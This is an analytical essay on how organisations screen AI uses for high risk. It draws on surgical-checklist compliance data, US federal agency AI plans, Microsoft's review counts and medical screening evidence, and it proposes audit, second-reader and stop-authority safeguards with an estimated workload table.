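Pressure from management can change what staff write down. *Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use* (Krstulović, Hrgović and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,437 surgical checklists at a large hospital in Split, Croatia. Average completeness rose from 78% to 86% after the director sent a letter saying that the checklist was mandatory. It rose to 92% after the quality department met each department head and head nurse four months later, and to 95% after the quality department reviewed the completeness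 of the forms with department heads during the annual audit, four months after those meetings.

The researchers scored the paper forms and did not observe operations or measure patients' outcomes. Every item offered "yes", "no" and "not applicable", and any of the three counted as complete. A nurse who circled an answer to every item after the patient had left would have produced a form scored as fully complete. The hospital's written procedure also made the person filling in the form personally accountable under Croatian law for completing it, which gave that person a reason not to leave blanks.

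Pressure improved the form fastest in the section that one person could complete alone. That section, a staff list that a nurse could fill in, rose from 71% to 100% after the letter. The sign-out at the end of the operation, when the team is supposed to pause and talk, rose only from 70% to 75% after the letter, then to 88% after the audit.

Teams may well have talked more too. But the Copenhagen nurses ticked nearly twice as many items as observers heard, so a 95% complete record is weak evidence of how much teams really used the checklist. Krstulović and colleagues could have learned more by watching 30 operations before the letter and 30 after it. A chief executive who demands a completed AI form for every project will probably get one, but would need to compare a few forms with the systems they describe to find out whether the answers are true.

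### How agencies and companies organise AI screening

US federal agencies all apply the same definition of high-impact AI, but they have organised the decision differently. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) compares about 20 of the compliance plans that agencies published that year:

- The Department of Energy set up a working group from across the department, which wrote a checklist guide for deciding whether a use is high-impact.
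- The Department of Transportation has a review committee that advises its chief data and AI officer on possible effects on rights and safety. A mandatory register records each high-impact decision, waiver and plan for reducing risk.
- The Department of Labor uses an impact assessment form to document how it meets the requirements for high-impact uses, and reviews the completed forms on an ongoing basis.

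Three smaller agencies said they had no high-impact uses and described how they would assess future ones.

The plans show what agencies meant to do in 2025, but a detailed plan did not guarantee results. Transportation's procedure was among the most detailed, yet the department was one of five that did not publicly meet the April 2026 deadline for safeguards. Labor, with a simpler procedure, said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements. Two departments are too few to show that the simpler approach works better.

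Agencies can also waive a safeguard that would increase overall risk or seriously impede their work. Nearly all the plans described how to grant a waiver, but FedScoop found no agency that reported granting one, and only four that said they had found no use that needed one. The public therefore could not tell whether most agencies were granting no waivers or not reporting them.

Companies publish even less about their procedures. Microsoft is one of the more open, and its count of more than 450 specialist reviews in a year shows that the process is actually used.

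Nobody has published the total number of sensitive uses at Microsoft, so the share that the company catches can't be calculated. Assuming every review concerned a truly sensitive use, the company caught at least 90% of them if there were 500 and about 30% if there were 1,500. The missing cases would include projects whose owners answered the questions wrongly and projects that nobody ever submitted, which are even harder to find. The company could estimate how many were never submitted by checking a random sample of launched products and internal tools for intake records. A count of reviews also doesn't show how many led to a change in the product or stopped a launch.

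### What the organisation has to provide

Researchers do not appear to have tested any of the following six conditions by comparing AI screens with and without it. The case for them comes from medical studies, individual AI failures and reasoning about how a screen can go wrong, and is stronger for some conditions than others.

Staff should be unable to buy or launch a system without a screening result. The evidence for this rule comes from individual government cases. A check at the purchasing stage would have had a good chance of finding the Small Business Administration's unlisted fraud pilot, which FedScoop linked to a contract. The check has to cover every purchase, not only those the buyer considers sensitive, or it would miss cases like the location data at Immigration and Customs Enforcement. It delays harmless purchases as well as risky ones. It also misses tools that nobody buys,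 such as a custom chatbot an employee sets up in software the organisation already has, so the organisation needs another check wherever staff put such tools into use.

Somebody other than the system's owner should confirm each "not high-risk" answer. In research ethics, university boards disagreed with about a fifth of the self-screening form's decisions, so a second reader can find answers to question. Australian federal agencies already require an approving officer, but there are no published figures on how many mistakes these officers catch. A junior analyst who reports to the owner is unlikely to be an effective check, because in aviation, first officers caught far fewer of their captains' deviations than captains caught of their first officers'. Confirmation also adds some delay to every harmless project, and a second reader who approves hundreds of forms may start approving them without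 reading.

The organisation should audit a random sample of cleared systems. Medical accuracy studies, such as the prostate cancer trial, provide strong evidence that misses can't be measured without checking cleared cases. The claim that audits deter false answers rests on economic theory. FedScoop mentions no agency that re-checks a random sample of its cleared uses, and California's follow-up didn't include such a sample either. Audits take up auditors' time and carry a political risk, because an organisation that looks for misses will find some and may then appear worse than one that never looked.

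Flagged systems need reviewers with enough time to act on them. The medical evidence is the most extensive, though much of it comes from non-randomised comparisons. The veterans' hospitals gave up a day of surgery and Michigan's team leaders gave about a tenth of their working time, whereas most leaders in the Carolinas struggled to find time. The American trial of suicide screening also suggests that finding people at risk helps little without follow-up. In AI, a staff shortage could explain the missing safeguard information in the federal inventory, but there are other possible explanations. Reviewers are the most expensive item on this list, and an organisation that can't afford them should probably ask fewer questions and review the most worrying systems properly.

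Owners should answer the form again when the use changes. A city might introduce a chatbot to explain housing benefit, and a year later caseworkers might start using it to decide which applications look incomplete. The original "no" on the form would then be wrong, even though the software is the same. The medical evidence on repeat screening, from San Francisco's dockworkers, is old and indirect. For AI there are rules, such as Canada's second questionnaire, but there is no published count of cleared systems that later became high-risk. Changes of use are hard to notice. A short yearly question about new purposes, new groups of people and new models would catch some cases with little effort, but it relies on the owner knowing what colleagues do with the tool.

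Finally, somebody must have the authority to stop a deployment. The evidence from Michigan's nurses and the transformed English unit supports this, but the Michigan account is retrospective and the English one concerns a single unit. Veterans Affairs has taken high-impact AI uses out of operation, so a government department can do it. The authority can fail when approval is slow, as it was when the Secret Service lost patience waiting for approval of its privacy assessment. A reviewer who can stop a project therefore also needs a deadline for deciding, and a senior executive who will back the decision when the project's owner complains. Stopping a useful system deprives people of its help, so it should be possible to overrule the reviewer in writing, under the name of whoever accepts the risk.

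### Whether the screen is still short

One objection is that a screen with all these conditions is no longer short. A gate, a second reader, an audit, a yearly question and a queue of reviews together sound like the bureaucracy that the form was supposed to replace. Heavier procedures may also lead owners to avoid the form.

The objection is partly right, but the form itself can stay short. The table below shows the estimated yearly workload for the invented organisation, where the form flags 160 of 1,000 systems and clears the other 840. The times are assumptions, and a working day is 7.5 hours.

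| Task | Number | Time for each | Staff days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Owner fills in the form | 1,000 | 20 minutes | 44 |
| Second person confirms "not high-risk" | 840 | 15 minutes | 28 |
| Random audit of cleared systems | 60 | 1 day | 60 |
| Yearly question about changes | 1,000 | 5 minutes | 11 |
| Full review of flagged systems | 160 | 5 days | 800 |
| Total | | | 943 |

The second reader, the audit and the yearly question together take 99 days, or about a tenth of the total. Full reviews take up most of the rest, and the organisation needs them anyway for a flag to have any effect. Reviewing all 1,000 systems in full would take 5,000 days, so triage saves about four-fifths of the effort. The owner of a harmless system spends 25 minutes a year on triage, unless auditors pick that system.

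The estimate leaves out the delay at the gate and the extra reviews the checks would create. If the second reader caught ten of the 30 high-risk systems that the form missed, sensitivity would rise from 70% to 80%, and reviewers would need another 50 days. Different assumptions would change the totals, but the checks would still take much less time than the reviews unless a full review took only a few hours.

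Small organisations can't divide the work this way. Most of the Dutch government bodies that reported AI systems had three or fewer, so a random sample would make little sense for them and a separate review team would have almost nothing to do. They could drop the sample and have someone from another organisation look at every system. At one day per system, this would take less than a week.
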